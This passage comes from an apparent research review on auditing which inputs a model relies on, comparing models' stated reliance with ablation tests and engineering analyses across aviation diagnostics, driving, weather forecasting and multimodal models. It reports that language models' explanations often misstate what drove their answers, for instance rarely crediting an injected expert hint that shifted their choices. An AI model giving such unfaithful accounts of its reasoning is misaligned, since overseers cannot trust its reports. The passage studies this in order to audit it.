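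Zhang and colleagues also tried to reduce the user's influence by moving the model's internal state partway back to where it had been before the model saw either source. In the two models they tested, accuracy on the motion readings rose from 0–2 percent to 22–28 percent. That is about the level of guessing, so the models relied less on the user but not clearly more on the sensors. But accuracy fell when the models received only sensor data. Translating the sensor data into words raised Llama's accuracy over all the conflicts from 4.0 to 15.5 percent but didn't improve Qwen3-4B's overall score.

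### Sensors cited in aircraft fault reports

Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft*, used failure mode analysis both to simulate faults and to help a language model explain them. They simulated a Cessna 172P, a light aircraft, with 23 sensor channels and 19 types of engine fault. Each fault affects the sensors through the physics of the engine; a faulty oil cooler, for example, raises the oil temperature, which thins the oil and lowers its pressure. For each flight with a fault, they also simulated the same flight without it and subtracted one set of readings from the other. The differences, called residuals, show how the fault affected each sensor.

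A neural network identified the fault from the residuals and the raw readings. DeepSeek-Chat, a language model, then wrote a diagnostic report. Its prompt contained the network's most likely diagnoses and the channels with abnormal residuals. In one version, the prompt also contained FMEA entries describing how each candidate fault develops and which sensors it affects. The table compares both versions with a fixed template filled in without a language model.

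| Measure, from 0 to 1 | With FMEA entries | Without FMEA entries | Fixed template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited sensor evidence agrees with the residuals | 0.910 | 0.908 | 0.973 |
| Report covers the FMEA chain of causes | 0.706 | 0.343 | 0.950 |
| Diagnosis agrees with the network's | 0.940 | 0.939 | 0.976 |
| Hallucination rate | 0.122 | 0.152 | 0.054 |

Adding the FMEA entries to the prompt doubled the coverage of causes but barely changed the sensor evidence, which is unsurprising because both prompts already listed the abnormal channels. The score of 0.91 therefore mainly measures how accurately the language model repeats information from its prompt, and the template does this better. Most hallucinations referred to sensors outside the residual analysis.

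The coverage score has a similar weakness, since it rises when the report includes causes that the prompt may already contain. Wei and colleagues also took their FMEA knowledge from the system that simulated the faults, so agreement between that knowledge and those faults is not independent evidence that the analysis would hold for a real engine.

These reports are hard to treat as stated reliance, mainly because the language model explains a diagnosis made by another model. It might correctly cite a rise in oil temperature when the network recognised the fault from the oil pressure. To check this, the experimenters would have to remove individual sensors from the network's input, which they didn't do.

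Removing whole types of input changed the network's F1 score, which was 0.959 with both residuals and raw readings, 0.990 with the residuals alone and 0.856 with the raw readings alone. The raw readings therefore have a negative leave-one-out score, even though they support a fairly good diagnosis by themselves.

### Splitting a fusion model's output by sensor

Park, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion*, studied networks that detect vehicles around a car by combining camera images with radar data, lidar data or both. They examined each sensor's contribution inside the network itself.

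Their method runs the network twice. In the first run, the network receives all the data, and the method records how each unit scales its input. The second run keeps these scales fixed, which makes the network linear, and processes each sensor's data separately. For a network with a camera and a radar, the results add up exactly:

output = camera part + radar part + leftover part

The leftover part includes the network's built-in constants and interactions between the sensors.

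This decomposition can give a different answer from ablation. Suppose a unit outputs its total input if the total is positive, and zero otherwise. It receives 2 from the camera, −5 from the radar and 1 from a constant, so the total is −2 and the output is zero. The decomposition fixes the scale at zero and gives neither sensor any credit. But removing the radar would raise both the total and the output to 3, so ablation reveals that the radar was suppressing the unit.

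Park and colleagues tested their method by replacing one sensor's data with data from an unrelated scene. When they replaced the radar data, the new radar part had a correlation of only 0.05 with the original, while the camera part had a correlation of 1.00. When they replaced the camera data, the correlations were 0.15 for the camera part and 1.00 for the radar part. The correlations of 1.00 follow from the design, because the scales stay fixed and each part is calculated without the other sensor's data. They confirm that the parts are separate, but not that the parts predict how the network would behave if a sensor failed.

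The leftover part could also detect some vehicles, so the camera and radar parts don't account for everything the network detects. The problem is greater in networks that use attention, which multiplies signals from different sensors together. Park and colleagues note that their method can't fully assign these products to a single sensor. The method's main advantage over Shapley values is speed, since it needs only two runs.

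### A driving model that relied on its own motion

*OpenDriveVLA* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that cameras contributed surprisingly little to a driving model's average performance. The model plans a car's path for the next three seconds from camera images, the car's current state, its recent motion and a command such as "turn right". The researchers removed each input in turn from the smallest version, which has half a billion parameters.

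| Inputs | Average path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.68 m | 0.26% |
| Without camera images | 0.77 m | 0.29% |
| Without the command | 0.80 m | 0.33% |
| Without recent motion | 1.30 m | 1.14% |
| Without the car's current state | 1.34 m | 0.77% |

Removing the model's entire view of the road increased its average error by only 9 centimetres, while removing either type of information about the car's own motion nearly doubled the error. The researchers attribute this to the dataset, in which cars often continue moving as they were. A model that extends the recent motion therefore usually predicts a path close to the one the human driver took.

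The researchers don't state whether they retrained the model for each row, so part of the increase in error may come from unfamiliar inputs. The test is also open-loop, meaning it compares the planned path with a recorded drive and the car never follows the plan. On a real road, small errors could build up and put the car in situations where its past motion is a poor guide.

A failure analysis would hardly rank the cameras as the least important input, because the car's past motion can't reveal that a pedestrian has just stepped into the road. An engineer who read only this table might rank them last. Suppose removing the cameras adds 5 centimetres of error in 99 percent of scenes and 4 metres in the other 1 percent. The average increase is only about 9 centimetres. Engineering importance gives weight to rare scenes because of the harm they can cause, so the fair comparison is with an ablation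 in each hazardous scenario, where Werling and colleagues also estimate sensor performance.

### What a three-way comparison would test

None of these studies combines a model's stated reliance, an ablation of individual sensors and an engineering analysis for the same system. Wei and colleagues' simulator has many of the necessary parts. Engineers could use its physics and noise levels to calculate how often the best possible diagnosis would be wrong if a given sensor failed, and from this derive each sensor's risk achievement worth. They would need to do this before examining the model. The model would have to make the diagnosis itself and predict what it would conclude without each sensor. Experimenters would then remove the sensors, one at a time and in physically related groups, and record the changed diagnoses and the increase in errors.

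This would allow three comparisons. Comparing the model's predictions with its changed diagnoses would test whether its statements are faithful. Comparing the increase in errors with risk achievement worth would test whether the model depends on the sensors that matter most for the task. Comparing the model's statements with the engineering analysis would test whether it can identify the sensors that ought to matter.

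The faulty oil cooler shows why all three measures are needed. The FMEA links this fault to both oil temperature and oil pressure. If the model can identify the fault from pressure alone, removing the temperature sensor won't change its diagnosis. A statement by the model that the temperature reading is essential would then agree with the FMEA but misdescribe the model's own behaviour. To test whether the model is repeating the FMEA, the experimenters could edit the FMEA entry in its prompt to name an irrelevant sensor. If the model starts to cite that sensor but its diagnoses still depend on oil pressure, its statements come from the FMEA and not from the way it reaches a diagnosis.

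## Weather and satellite observations

Weather centres have long compared ablation experiments with calculated measures of importance. Their forecasting systems combine readings from satellites, balloons, aircraft, ships and ground stations, and the centres need to know which instruments are worth paying for. The systems output temperatures, winds and pressures without stating which instruments these depended on, so there is no stated reliance to compare. Meteorologists therefore compare ablation with two measures that they calculate from the system's equations.

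A forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, called the analysis. The system produces the analysis by correcting its previous short-range forecast, called the background, with new observations. The size of each correction depends on the errors that engineers expect in the background and in the observation, as with inverse-variance weights. The system then forecasts the next background from the analysis, so an observation can affect forecasts long after the system has used it.

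### Removal, influence and credit

An observing-system experiment, or data denial experiment, is a large-scale leave-one-out test. Meteorologists run the whole system for weeks or months without one type of observation, then compare its forecast errors with those of a control run that uses everything. *Methods for assessing the impact of current and future components* (Healy, Bormann and colleagues, 2024) calls this the "gold standard", provided that the rest of the observing system stays in place. Each experiment requires a full rerun, so centres usually test only a few large groups of observations.

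Degrees of freedom for signal (DFS) measures how strongly the observations influence the analysis. If raising one temperature reading by 1 degree raises the analysis at that place by 0.3 degrees, the reading has an influence of 0.3. DFS is the sum over all observations:

DFS = Σ ∂(analysis at observation i) / ∂(observation i)

Hu, Dance and colleagues (2023), in *On methods for assessment of the influence and impact of observations*, write degrees of freedom for signal (DFS) as tr(HK), where K contains the weights and H converts the model's variables into the quantities that the instruments measure. In a simple linear system, the weights depend on the expected errors and not on the readings, so engineers can calculate DFS before any observation arrives. This makes DFS the closest of the three measures to engineering importance. However, it measures only how far observations move the analysis,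 not whether they make it more accurate.

Forecast sensitivity to observation impact (FSOI) divides up the credit for a better forecast. The system makes two forecasts for the same time, one from the analysis and one from the background. If their errors are a and b, the change in squared error is

a² − b² = (a − b) × (a + b)

The factor a − b is the difference between the two forecasts, which is the combined effect of all the observations. Each observation's share is therefore

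FSOI(i) = effect of observation i on the forecast × (a + b)

A negative value means that the observation reduced the error. In a real weather model, the calculation uses an adjoint, a program that traces forecast errors back to the starting conditions. This method scores every observation at once, but relies on a linear approximation that works only for short-range forecasts. Slides from ECMWF, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, put the limit at 48 hours. According to the slides, FSOI describes the current system and can't show what would happen without a type of data.

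### An example with two thermometers

Suppose the true temperature is 10 degrees, the background is 13, and thermometers A and B read 11 and 9. If the system expects the same error variance from all three, the analysis is their average, 11. If the forecast simply repeats the analysis, the squared error falls from 9 to 1. A lowered the estimate by 2/3 of a degree and B by 4/3. Multiplying these changes by the sum of the errors before and after (3 + 1 = 4) gives an FSOI of −2.7 for A and −5.3 for B. Both thermometers were wrong by 1 degree, but B's score is twice as large because its error happened to offset the background's. Single scores are therefore noisy, so meteorologists average them over many cases.

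In a simple example, the background and the observations all have an error variance of 1. With one observation, the observation and the background each have an influence of 1/2 on the analysis, which has an error variance of 1/2. With two observations, each has an influence of 1/3 and the variance falls to 1/3. On average, FSOI credits each of the two with 1/3, half of the total reduction of 2/3. But removing one raises the variance by only 1/6, from 1/3 to 1/2, because the remaining observation's influence rises from 1/3 to 1/2 and partly compensates.

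*Observation Impact Metrics In Nwp* (2021) reports that FSOI also exceeds the effect of removing observations in most global forecasting experiments that use both. This theoretical study links the gap to several properties of forecasting systems, including how the model spreads information between variables and how fast errors grow. It finds that systems handle missing data well when the data mainly concern variables that other instruments observe well, and badly when they concern poorly observed variables.

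The three measures diverge further if the engineers' assumptions are wrong. The table shows the average results when B's true error variance is 4 but the system still assumes it is 1.

| Measure | Either thermometer, errors as assumed | A, when B is worse than assumed | B, when B is worse than assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence on the analysis | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Error reduction credited by FSOI | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
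| Rise in error variance after removal | 0.17 | 0.58 | −0.17 |

B has as much influence as before, but FSOI shows no benefit from it, and the removal test shows that it makes the analysis worse. If the system weighted B correctly, the error variance would be 0.44 with B and 0.50 without it. A negative score can therefore mean that the system is using a useful source badly.

Real systems have similar problems. Hu and colleagues describe a test of the UK Met Office's regional system in which wind measurements from Doppler radar had up to three times the influence that theory predicted. Poor assumptions about how the measurements relate to the model's variables caused the excess.

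The effect of removing an observation also depends on how many others there are. Healy and colleagues illustrate this with a system like the one above. The first observation lowers the standard deviation of the analysis error by 29 percent, but removing one observation out of ten raises it by only about 5 percent. They warn against adding instruments one after another and comparing the gains, because the gains depend on the order. Shapley values avoid this problem, but the reruns they require would be impractical for weather centres.

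Some researchers add an instrument to a system with few other observations to get a clearer signal, which is close to a sole-source test. Healy and colleagues caution that an instrument with an uncorrected bias may improve this sparse system but harm the full one.

### Where removal and FSOI agree

*Examination of observation impacts derived from observing system experiments* (Gelaro and Zhu, 2009) compared FSOI with observing system experiments in NASA's GEOS-5 system. Gelaro and Zhu removed eight sets of observations, one set at a time, and examined 24-hour forecasts for July 2005 and January 2006. Their error measure combined wind, temperature and surface pressure. FSOI's linear approximation accounted for about 85 percent of the actual error reduction.

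The methods largely agreed about which observations mattered most. Worldwide, both ranked radiosondes (instruments carried by weather balloons) and AMSU-A (a microwave instrument on several satellites) highest. Radiosondes ranked first in the Northern Hemisphere and AMSU-A in the Southern Hemisphere, where there are fewer conventional observations. In the tropics, removing observations had much larger effects than FSOI estimated, but the instruments' relative contributions were similar under both methods.

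The agreement in size outside the tropics is less informative than it looks, because Gelaro and Zhu divided the two results by different totals. They expressed FSOI as a share of the error reduction from all observations, and the effect of removing an instrument as a percentage of the control forecast's error. Using the first total for both would have made the removal effects nearly three times as large. The relative sizes of these effects are better evidence of agreement, because the same factor applies to every instrument and so leaves them unchanged.

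On a common scale, removal showed a larger effect than FSOI did in this study, the reverse of the usual pattern. One likely reason is that losses build up over time. FSOI scores each analysis separately and takes the background as given, but removing an instrument also makes every later background worse. When Gelaro and Zhu repeated three of the removals with the control run's background, the effects shrank by two thirds to four fifths. This brought the satellite wind result closer to FSOI but worsened agreement for radiosondes and AMSU-A on the original scales.

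The choice of "truth" may also have contributed. Gelaro and Zhu measured errors against the control run's own analysis, which favours forecasts made with the same observations. Healy and colleagues report an experiment that removed all conventional observations. The error in 12-hour wind forecasts in the northern extratropics rose by about 40 percent when measured against the operational analysis, but by 10 percent when measured against observations.

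FSOI and the removal experiments disagreed most about AMSU-A when it was removed completely. Without the instruments on one or two satellites, July forecasts for the Southern Hemisphere got worse by about as much as FSOI implied. Without all three, the errors on some days were twice those of the control run. FSOI can't capture such a jump because its score for three satellites is the sum of their individual scores.

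At the Met Office, Candy, Atkinson and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of satellite sounder data on global forecasts*, removed almost every main type of observation in turn from three months of forecasts in 2019. Removal and FSOI both showed large benefits from microwave and infrared instruments, but FSOI underestimated the benefit of radio occultation, which measures how signals from navigation satellites bend in the atmosphere. Radio occultation provided only 0.1 percent of the soundings, but removing it made the forecasts considerably worse.

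Candy and colleagues suggest that radio occultation may also serve as an anchor for bias correction. The forecasting system continually adjusts for systematic errors in other satellite instruments, and it needs some trustworthy measurements to keep these adjustments from drifting. A source can therefore matter because it keeps other sources accurate, and a method that measures only its direct effect on each forecast will miss this.

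Healy and colleagues conclude that FSOI and removal experiments are "largely consistent" if interpreted with care. This agreement is much closer than most studies of language models have found between stated reliance and ablation, but the test is also easier because FSOI uses the actual weights and equations of the forecasting system that the removal experiment disturbs. FSOI still fails to predict some of the effects of removal.

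### How the remaining observations gain importance

Removal experiments show the total loss but not how the impact of the remaining observations changes. Gelaro and Zhu therefore recalculated FSOI for the systems with missing observations. The table shows some of the changes. AIRS is an infrared satellite instrument, and satellite winds are wind estimates made by tracking features such as clouds in satellite images.

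Part of each increase is automatic, because the shares always add up to 100 percent. The fourth column gives the share each remaining observation type would have if the missing share were split among them in proportion to their original shares.

| Removed | Remaining type | Share before | Expected share | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMSU-A (January, global) | AIRS | just over 10% | about 14% | almost 20% |
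| AIRS (January, global) | AMSU-A | 24% | about 27% | 33% |
| Satellite winds (July, tropics) | Radiosondes | 28% | 33% | 47% |
| Radiosondes (July, tropics) | Satellite winds | 15% | 21% | over 30% |
| AMSU-A (July, tropics) | AIRS | 19% | 23% | 37% |

All five increases are well above the automatic increases, so these pairs of observations are partly redundant. Gelaro and Zhu suggest that this redundancy may explain why some weather centres saw only small or moderate improvements when they added AIRS, despite its high quality.

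Other observations depend on each other. When Gelaro and Zhu removed the satellite winds from the July system, AIRS went from providing 19 percent of the benefit in the tropics to doing slight harm. AIRS mainly measures temperature and humidity, and the system infers wind changes from these measurements using a relationship that works poorly near the equator. Direct wind measurements seem to limit the resulting errors. The standard removal experiment can't distinguish this dependence from redundancy because it measures only the overall change in error. Recalculating the importance of the remaining sources after each removal can, because a source gains importance if it was redundant with the removed one and loses importance if it depended on it.

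### Forecasts learned from observations

Newer systems use machine learning to forecast directly from observations. They include ECMWF's GraphDOP, Aardvark Weather (Allen and colleagues, 2025) and ObsCast, a regional system described in *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026). GraphDOP has no explicit matrix of weights, and engineers don't specify each instrument's expected error. Any advance estimate of an instrument's importance based on expected errors would therefore have to be calculated outside the model, as it would for a language model.

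FSOI can still be used, because machine-learning software can calculate how each input affects the output. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a smaller version of GraphDOP trained on selected instruments. The calculation compares each observation with the value GraphDOP predicted for it 12 hours earlier, so in effect it replaces a missing observation with a plausible value rather than a zero.

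Most types of observation reduced the error of GraphDOP's 12-hour forecasts in early 2023, but two channels of ATMS, a microwave instrument, increased it. Both channels mix signals from the surface and the atmosphere, and Laloyaux and colleagues think this mixture may be hard for GraphDOP to interpret.

The importance of an instrument also depended on how far ahead the model was forecasting, which a single ranking of the sources would hide. For temperatures about 1.5 kilometres above the Antarctic coast, radiosonde readings from that height accounted for about 3 percent of the impact in one-day forecasts, and one infrared satellite channel for 2 percent. At four days, the radiosondes' share fell to 0.5 percent and the satellite channel's rose to 3 percent. A nearby balloon provides good information about the next day's temperature, but the weather four days ahead depends on conditions much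 further away.

An accurate instrument can also get a poor FSOI score if the model is biased. GraphDOP's forecasts for northern Canada were slightly too cold. Readings colder than the model predicted tended to reinforce this bias and so increase the error, which could give them a poor score even if the thermometers were accurate. Warmer readings tended to reduce the error.

Laloyaux and colleagues proposed removing the observations that consistently score badly, either from the training data or only when making forecasts, but had not yet done so. It is therefore unclear whether FSOI scores predict the effects of removal as well in GraphDOP as they do in conventional systems.

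*FuXiWeather2* (2026) includes removal tests of a machine-learned system. It excludes individual satellite instruments from the observations given to the trained model and compares the results with a control run that uses all of them. The tests cover two versions of the model, one trained on real observations and the other on a mixture of real and simulated ones. This design is useful because both versions use the same instruments, so if removing an instrument harms one version more than the other, the difference comes from the training and not from the quality of the instrument.

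Researchers also continue to run conventional removal experiments. At a workshop in summer 2026, Lindskog presented ECMWF's work on forecasts made without data from drifting ocean buoys (*Drifting buoys data denial studies and impact of field campaign data*, 2026).

### Soil moisture from reflected satellite signals

Removal tests with retraining are more practical for smaller models. In *The Muon Space GNSS-R Surface Soil Moisture Product*, Roberts, Colwell and colleagues (2024) used them on a neural network that estimates moisture in the top 5 centimetres of soil. The researchers work for Muon Space, which makes the product. The network's main input is a map of the power of navigation signals reflected from the ground, but it also receives information about vegetation, soil, terrain, land cover and location. The researchers trained it to reproduce soil moisture estimates from NASA's SMAP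 satellite.

Roberts and colleagues explain that an input is useful to the model only if it is physically relevant, meaning that it helps to interpret the reflected signal, and varies often enough in the training data for the model to learn from it. An extensive wildfire, for example, could strongly affect soil moisture but occurs too rarely to influence training much. An input that varies constantly but is unrelated to soil moisture would be equally unimportant.

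This distinction is one reason engineering importance and ablation can disagree. A physically relevant input might have a low ablation score because the model had too few examples to learn from, which is a reason to collect more data rather than discard the input.

The researchers measured each input's importance by training a model without it and comparing that model's accuracy with that of a model trained on all the inputs. They chose this over shuffling an input's values because the effect of shuffling depends on how those values are distributed. Retraining removes the input's contribution completely. Because this required many training runs, they used only about a quarter of the data available for the final model. They also trained one model ten times from different random starting points to see how much accuracy varied by chance.

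Removing the reflected-signal map and everything derived from it reduced accuracy the most. Location, vegetation and land cover also mattered. Roberts and colleagues think the model uses location and land cover to learn what is typical of each region, and vegetation to learn seasonal patterns. Removing any one of the other inputs made little difference, probably because the retrained models learned to use the remaining correlated inputs instead, but removing several together noticeably reduced accuracy.

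The researchers expected small-scale surface roughness to be an important input because it changes how the ground reflects signals, but ablation showed that including it barely improved the model. They suspect that the available roughness data had been derived from land-cover maps, which the model already received. The test may therefore show only that this dataset added nothing new, and they plan to repeat it with roughness data from another source.

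Another input, SMAP's average moisture for each location, improved the model's score but made the product worse in the researchers' judgement. The model's estimates matched SMAP much more closely, but they also reproduced its flaws, including blurred detail and excess moisture near large bodies of water. The researchers left the input out and accepted the lower score. A removal test would have ranked the averages as valuable because it would have scored the estimates against SMAP. Engineers who knew the satellite's limitations could see that part of the improvement came from copying its errors.

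## Combining the measures and checking the audit

The comparisons so far differ in their sources, scales and references, so they can't be combined into one figure for how well the three measures agree. The table lists them side by side, including the studies by Li and colleagues on table columns, Javadov and colleagues on missing images and text, Yan and colleagues on citations, and Plunkett and colleagues on known weights.

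| Sources | Measures compared | Importance fixed in advance | Agreement found | Likely reasons for divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy text and images | Answers from one source and from both | None; optimal weights calculated from the model's own answers | A weighted sum explained 69–86% of the variation in joint scores, but with biased weights | Models discount each source when the other is present; noisy scores |
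| Table columns | Stated ranking, leave-one-out | Advance reference: mutual information with the label | Average correlation of 0.06 between stated and ablation rankings | The question concerned the label, not the model's own decisions; some models were near chance |
| Images and text | Predicted answers, removal and restoration | Advance reference in one task: annotated camera | Answers changed more often than predicted in 78 of 80 settings | Models predict that their answer will stay the same; sensitivity to the prompt |
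| Documents, audio and video | Citations, removal | Advance reference: evidence marked by people | F1 of 0.22–0.39 between citations and marked documents | Redundant passages; facts the model already knew |
| Attributes of a product | Stated weights, weights recovered by regression | Planted weights | Correlation of 0.50–0.54, or about 0.75 after training on reports | Few choices per agent; reports develop later than choices |
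| Car sensors | Removal, calculated for an ideal system | True engineering importance: fault trees | Same order as one importance measure, reverse order of another | The measures suit different decisions |
| Weather observations | Removal, calculated credit for forecasts | Close to true engineering importance: influence based on expected errors | Removal and credit largely consistent in order, less so in size | Other observations compensate; losses build up |

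Only the sensor and weather cases come close to a true engineering analysis, and neither includes stated reliance. Several of the divergences come partly from how the comparison was designed. An auditor can avoid some of them by deciding what the audit is for before running the model.

### An audit step by step

Suppose the shop that sells the pesto also runs the AI assistant and wants to know whether the assistant should answer allergy questions when a customer sends no photo. An audit could go as follows.

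1. State the decision that the audit has to inform. Fault-tree measures can rank the same sensors in opposite orders, depending on the decision. Here, the shop needs to know how many more allergens the assistant would miss without the photo.
2. Work out the engineering importance before running the model. If the page is wrong one time in ten and the photo one time in a hundred, even an ideal assistant would make ten times as many mistakes without the photo. If there are no such error rates, choose an advance reference and label it as one.
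3. List the sources and group those with a common origin, such as a page that the shop typed from the label. Choose the removal method, the definition of a changed answer and the situations to test, including rare but dangerous ones. Record these choices before seeing any results.
4. Run the assistant several times on each question with all its sources and an ordinary prompt. This shows how often the answer changes when nothing has been removed.
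5. In separate runs, ask the assistant what it would answer from each source alone and without each source. These can't replace the ordinary runs, because asking for a report can change the answer.
6. Remove each source, then keep each one alone, then remove the groups. Count changed answers and new mistakes separately. If there are too many sources for this, estimate their effects from random removals and check the estimates on new removals with the linear datamodeling score.
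7. Compare the assistant's predictions with its changed answers, and compare its new mistakes with the engineering importance. For the second comparison, calculate what an ideal system would score under the same removals.
8. Check the audit itself, then report each measure separately with its uncertainty.

To estimate uncertainty, Javadov and colleagues resampled their driving questions 10,000 times and reported the range containing the middle 95 percent of the results. This range reflects the choice of questions but not the choice of prompt or method of removing sources, so an auditor should repeat at least part of the audit with a second prompt and a second removal method.

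### Reading the measures together

Averaging the three measures into one reliance score would hide the disagreements between them, which are the most useful results. Suppose the photo scores 0.9 for stated reliance, 0.1 for ablation and 0.8 for engineering importance, while the page scores 0.6 on all three. Both average 0.6, but the photo's scores suggest that the assistant may be neglecting a source that it reports using and ought to use. Averaging is appropriate for noisy readings of the same quantity, such as those from two thermometers in one room, but these measures capture different quantities.

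The table gives the likely interpretation of each combination. The auditor should set the boundary between high and low in advance, and count an ablation score as high only if it clearly exceeds the change between identical runs.

| Stated | Leave-one-out | Engineering | Likely reading | Useful next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The model relies on an important source and reports it | Repeat in rare, dangerous situations |
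| High | High | Low | The model openly relies on a weak source, or the engineers overlooked useful information in it | Make the source wrong and count the mistakes |
| High | Low | High | The model neglects the source, or another source can replace it | Sole-source test |
| High | Low | Low | The model credits a source that hardly affects it, or another source can replace it | Sole-source test |
| Low | High | High | The model uses an important source without reporting it | Ask again in different words |
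| Low | High | Low | The model uses a hidden shortcut, or the removal itself disturbed it | Control edit |
| Low | Low | High | The model neglects the source or can't read it, or another source can replace it | Sole-source test |
| Low | Low | Low | The source probably doesn't matter | Remove it together with related sources |

The sole-source test separates neglect from redundancy. If the photo alone restores the assistant's original answer, the assistant can use the photo, and the low leave-one-out score probably means the page can replace it. If the photo alone doesn't restore the answer, the assistant is neglecting the photo or can't read it. The test fails for sources that are only useful together, like the parts of a split passcode, which the auditor has to remove in pairs.

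Passing the sole-source test doesn't show which source the assistant used when it had both. To test this, the auditor can make the sources disagree, for example by changing "cashews" to "walnuts" on the page, and check which nut the assistant names. As with the earlier conflicts between passages and memory, the result is only indirect evidence about the original answer.

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) found a clear case of high ablation-based reliance and low stated reliance on the same source. The source was a sentence added to multiple-choice questions, claiming that a domain expert had picked a particular wrong option. Adding it made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked to explain their answers, three of the four models tested credited the expert at most 1.8 percent of the time, and the fourth 6.4 percent. An auditor who relied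 on the explanations would almost always have missed the influence.

### Asking first and ablating selectively

Rerunning the model on every question takes a lot of compute, so an auditor might first ask the model whether it has enough evidence and rerun only the cases in which it answers no. In the study by Javadov and colleagues, this method would typically have found more than half of the changed answers on the driving questions, but on film genres it would have worked little better than choosing inputs at random.

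A safer design is to rerun all the flagged cases and a random sample of the rest. The estimated rate of change is then

(changes among flagged cases + unflagged cases × rate of change in the sample) / all cases

Suppose the model flags 165 of 1,000 questions, and the answers to 160 of them change when the auditor restores the missing source. The auditor also reruns a random sample of 100 of the 835 unflagged questions and finds 15 changes. The estimated share of all answers that would change is (160 + 835 × 0.15) / 1,000, or about 29 percent, with a standard error of about 3 points. This takes 265 reruns instead of 1,000. Without the random sample, the auditor would have found only the 160 changes and could not have estimated how many the model missed.

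An auditor can check citations the same way, by removing all the cited documents and a random selection of the uncited ones, since uncited sources can affect a decision as much as cited ones. Javadov and colleagues advise that, in safety-relevant settings, a model's claim to have enough evidence should not replace behavioural tests.

### Using stated weights to steer the answer

A developer can also use a model's stated weights to change how it answers. *MAD* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that take video and audio. Its method, Modality-Adaptive Decoding, is meant to stop one input from causing false claims about the other. For example, a model may report the sound of a hammer because the video shows a silent one.

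The method first asks the model whether the question needs audio, video or both. It then converts the model's scores for these three replies into weights that add up to 1. As the model writes its answer, the method compares the score of each possible next word with and without a distorted input. In its simplest form, the adjustment for one input is

adjusted score = s + 2.5 × w × (s − s′)

where s is the word's score with the input intact, s′ is its score with the input distorted, and w is the stated weight. The full method combines four such comparisons. The factor 2.5 sets the strength of the adjustment, and Chung and colleagues chose it by trying several values on samples of the test data.

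Suppose the model is asked whether it can hear a hammer. "Yes" scores 1.5 whether the audio is intact or distorted, because the model is responding to the video. "No" scores 1.0 with the audio intact and 0.2 with it distorted. If the weight for audio is 0.8, "no" rises to 2.6 and the model answers correctly. If the weight is 0.1, "no" rises only to 1.2 and the model still answers "yes". The correction therefore depends on the model giving audio a high weight when the question is about sound.

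The method raised VideoLLaMA2-AV's accuracy from 73.5 to 81.3 percent on CMM, which tests for false claims caused by relying too much on one kind of input. Weighting all three replies equally raised it to 79.4 percent, so the comparison between intact and distorted inputs accounts for 5.9 of the 7.8 points and the model's own weights for the other 1.9. Using only the option with the highest weight gave 78.7 percent, slightly worse than equal weights.

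Chung and colleagues also checked the weights on 300 questions about video, audio or both, and found that the highest average weight matched the type of question. This shows that the model can identify what a question requires, but not that it can report which input it would have used without the steering, because the researchers didn't prompt it for that. The steering also makes the model's behaviour follow its stated weights more closely, so better agreement with ablation afterwards wouldn't be evidence of self-knowledge. An auditor would have to test the steered system as a new system.

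### Planted reliance and shortcuts

An auditor can check a measurement method by applying it to a model whose reliance is already known. In *Which Modality Decides?*, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on images of digits, each paired with a text containing an unrelated number. One classifier had to name the digit and another the number. The first was right 95 percent of the time and the second 100 percent, which would be impossible without using the correct source.

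The researchers then tested several methods on 100 inputs for each classifier. The table shows how often each method gave the most credit to the correct source.

| Method | Classifier that reads the image | Classifier that reads the text |
|---|---|---|
| Input × Gradient | 94% | 12% |
| KernelSHAP | 100% | 40% |
| MM-SHAP | 28% | 97% |
| InterSHAP | 100% | 100% |
| Counterfactual Modality Attribution | 100% | 100% |

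Input × Gradient and KernelSHAP usually credited the image even when the classifier relied on the text, while MM-SHAP had the opposite bias. Testing on only one of the classifiers would have made a biased method look accurate. An auditor should therefore test each method on several models, each deliberately made to rely on a different source.

Counterfactual Modality Attribution is the researchers' own method. It generates an edited image and text that together change the classifier's answer, then restores the original image, the original text or both. If v is the log-odds of the original answer, the contributions are

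image = v(image restored) − v(neither restored)

text = v(text restored) − v(neither restored)

interaction = v(both restored) − v(image restored) − v(text restored) + v(neither restored)

Shapley values split the interaction equally between the two sources, so they can't distinguish copies from complements. Reporting the interaction separately makes the difference visible. In the earlier example with 40 points to explain, two copies would contribute 40 each and have an interaction of −40, while two complements would contribute 0 each and have an interaction of 40.

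Hasić and colleagues also planted shortcuts. In one dataset, a small mark in the corner of 2 percent of the images revealed the answer. In another, a hospital marker appeared in 6 percent of the medical images and indicated an abnormal result. Because a model may not learn to rely on a planted shortcut, the researchers first checked whether the classifiers followed these shortcuts when other evidence contradicted them, and kept only the cases in which the classifiers did.

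The method looks for predictions with an unusual pattern of contributions. With a threshold of 10 percent, it flagged every case that followed an image shortcut and 74 percent of those that followed a text shortcut, with no false alarms. But the two datasets had only 15 and 10 shortcut-free inputs. Zero false alarms in 15 inputs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 18 percent.

A bigger limitation is that the method can find only unusual reliance. If a shortcut affected half of all predictions, its pattern would look normal. The planted shortcuts were also simple and visible, so success on them doesn't guarantee that a method would find a subtle shortcut a model learned by itself.

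### Control edits and predicted failures

Removing part of an input can change an answer because the edit looks strange. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, used control edits to separate this effect from reliance. They asked vision-language models whether an object was in a picture and measured how much the models relied on cues such as the rest of the scene. For example, a desk with a keyboard and a monitor suggests that a mouse is there too.

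To measure reliance on the scene, they erased the object from a photo, left its usual companions in place and asked whether it was there. As a control, they asked about an unrelated absent object in the same edited photo. Then

reliance = error when the cue misleads − error in the control

Any general damage from the edit affects both terms and largely cancels out. Mohammad and Younis also made placebo edits, which shouldn't change the answer. On two models, these edits shifted the answers about a tenth as much as erasing the object did.

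A further check is whether the measured reliance predicts mistakes in new conditions. With one cue, their prediction is

predicted error = ordinary error + reliance × share of questions on which the cue misleads

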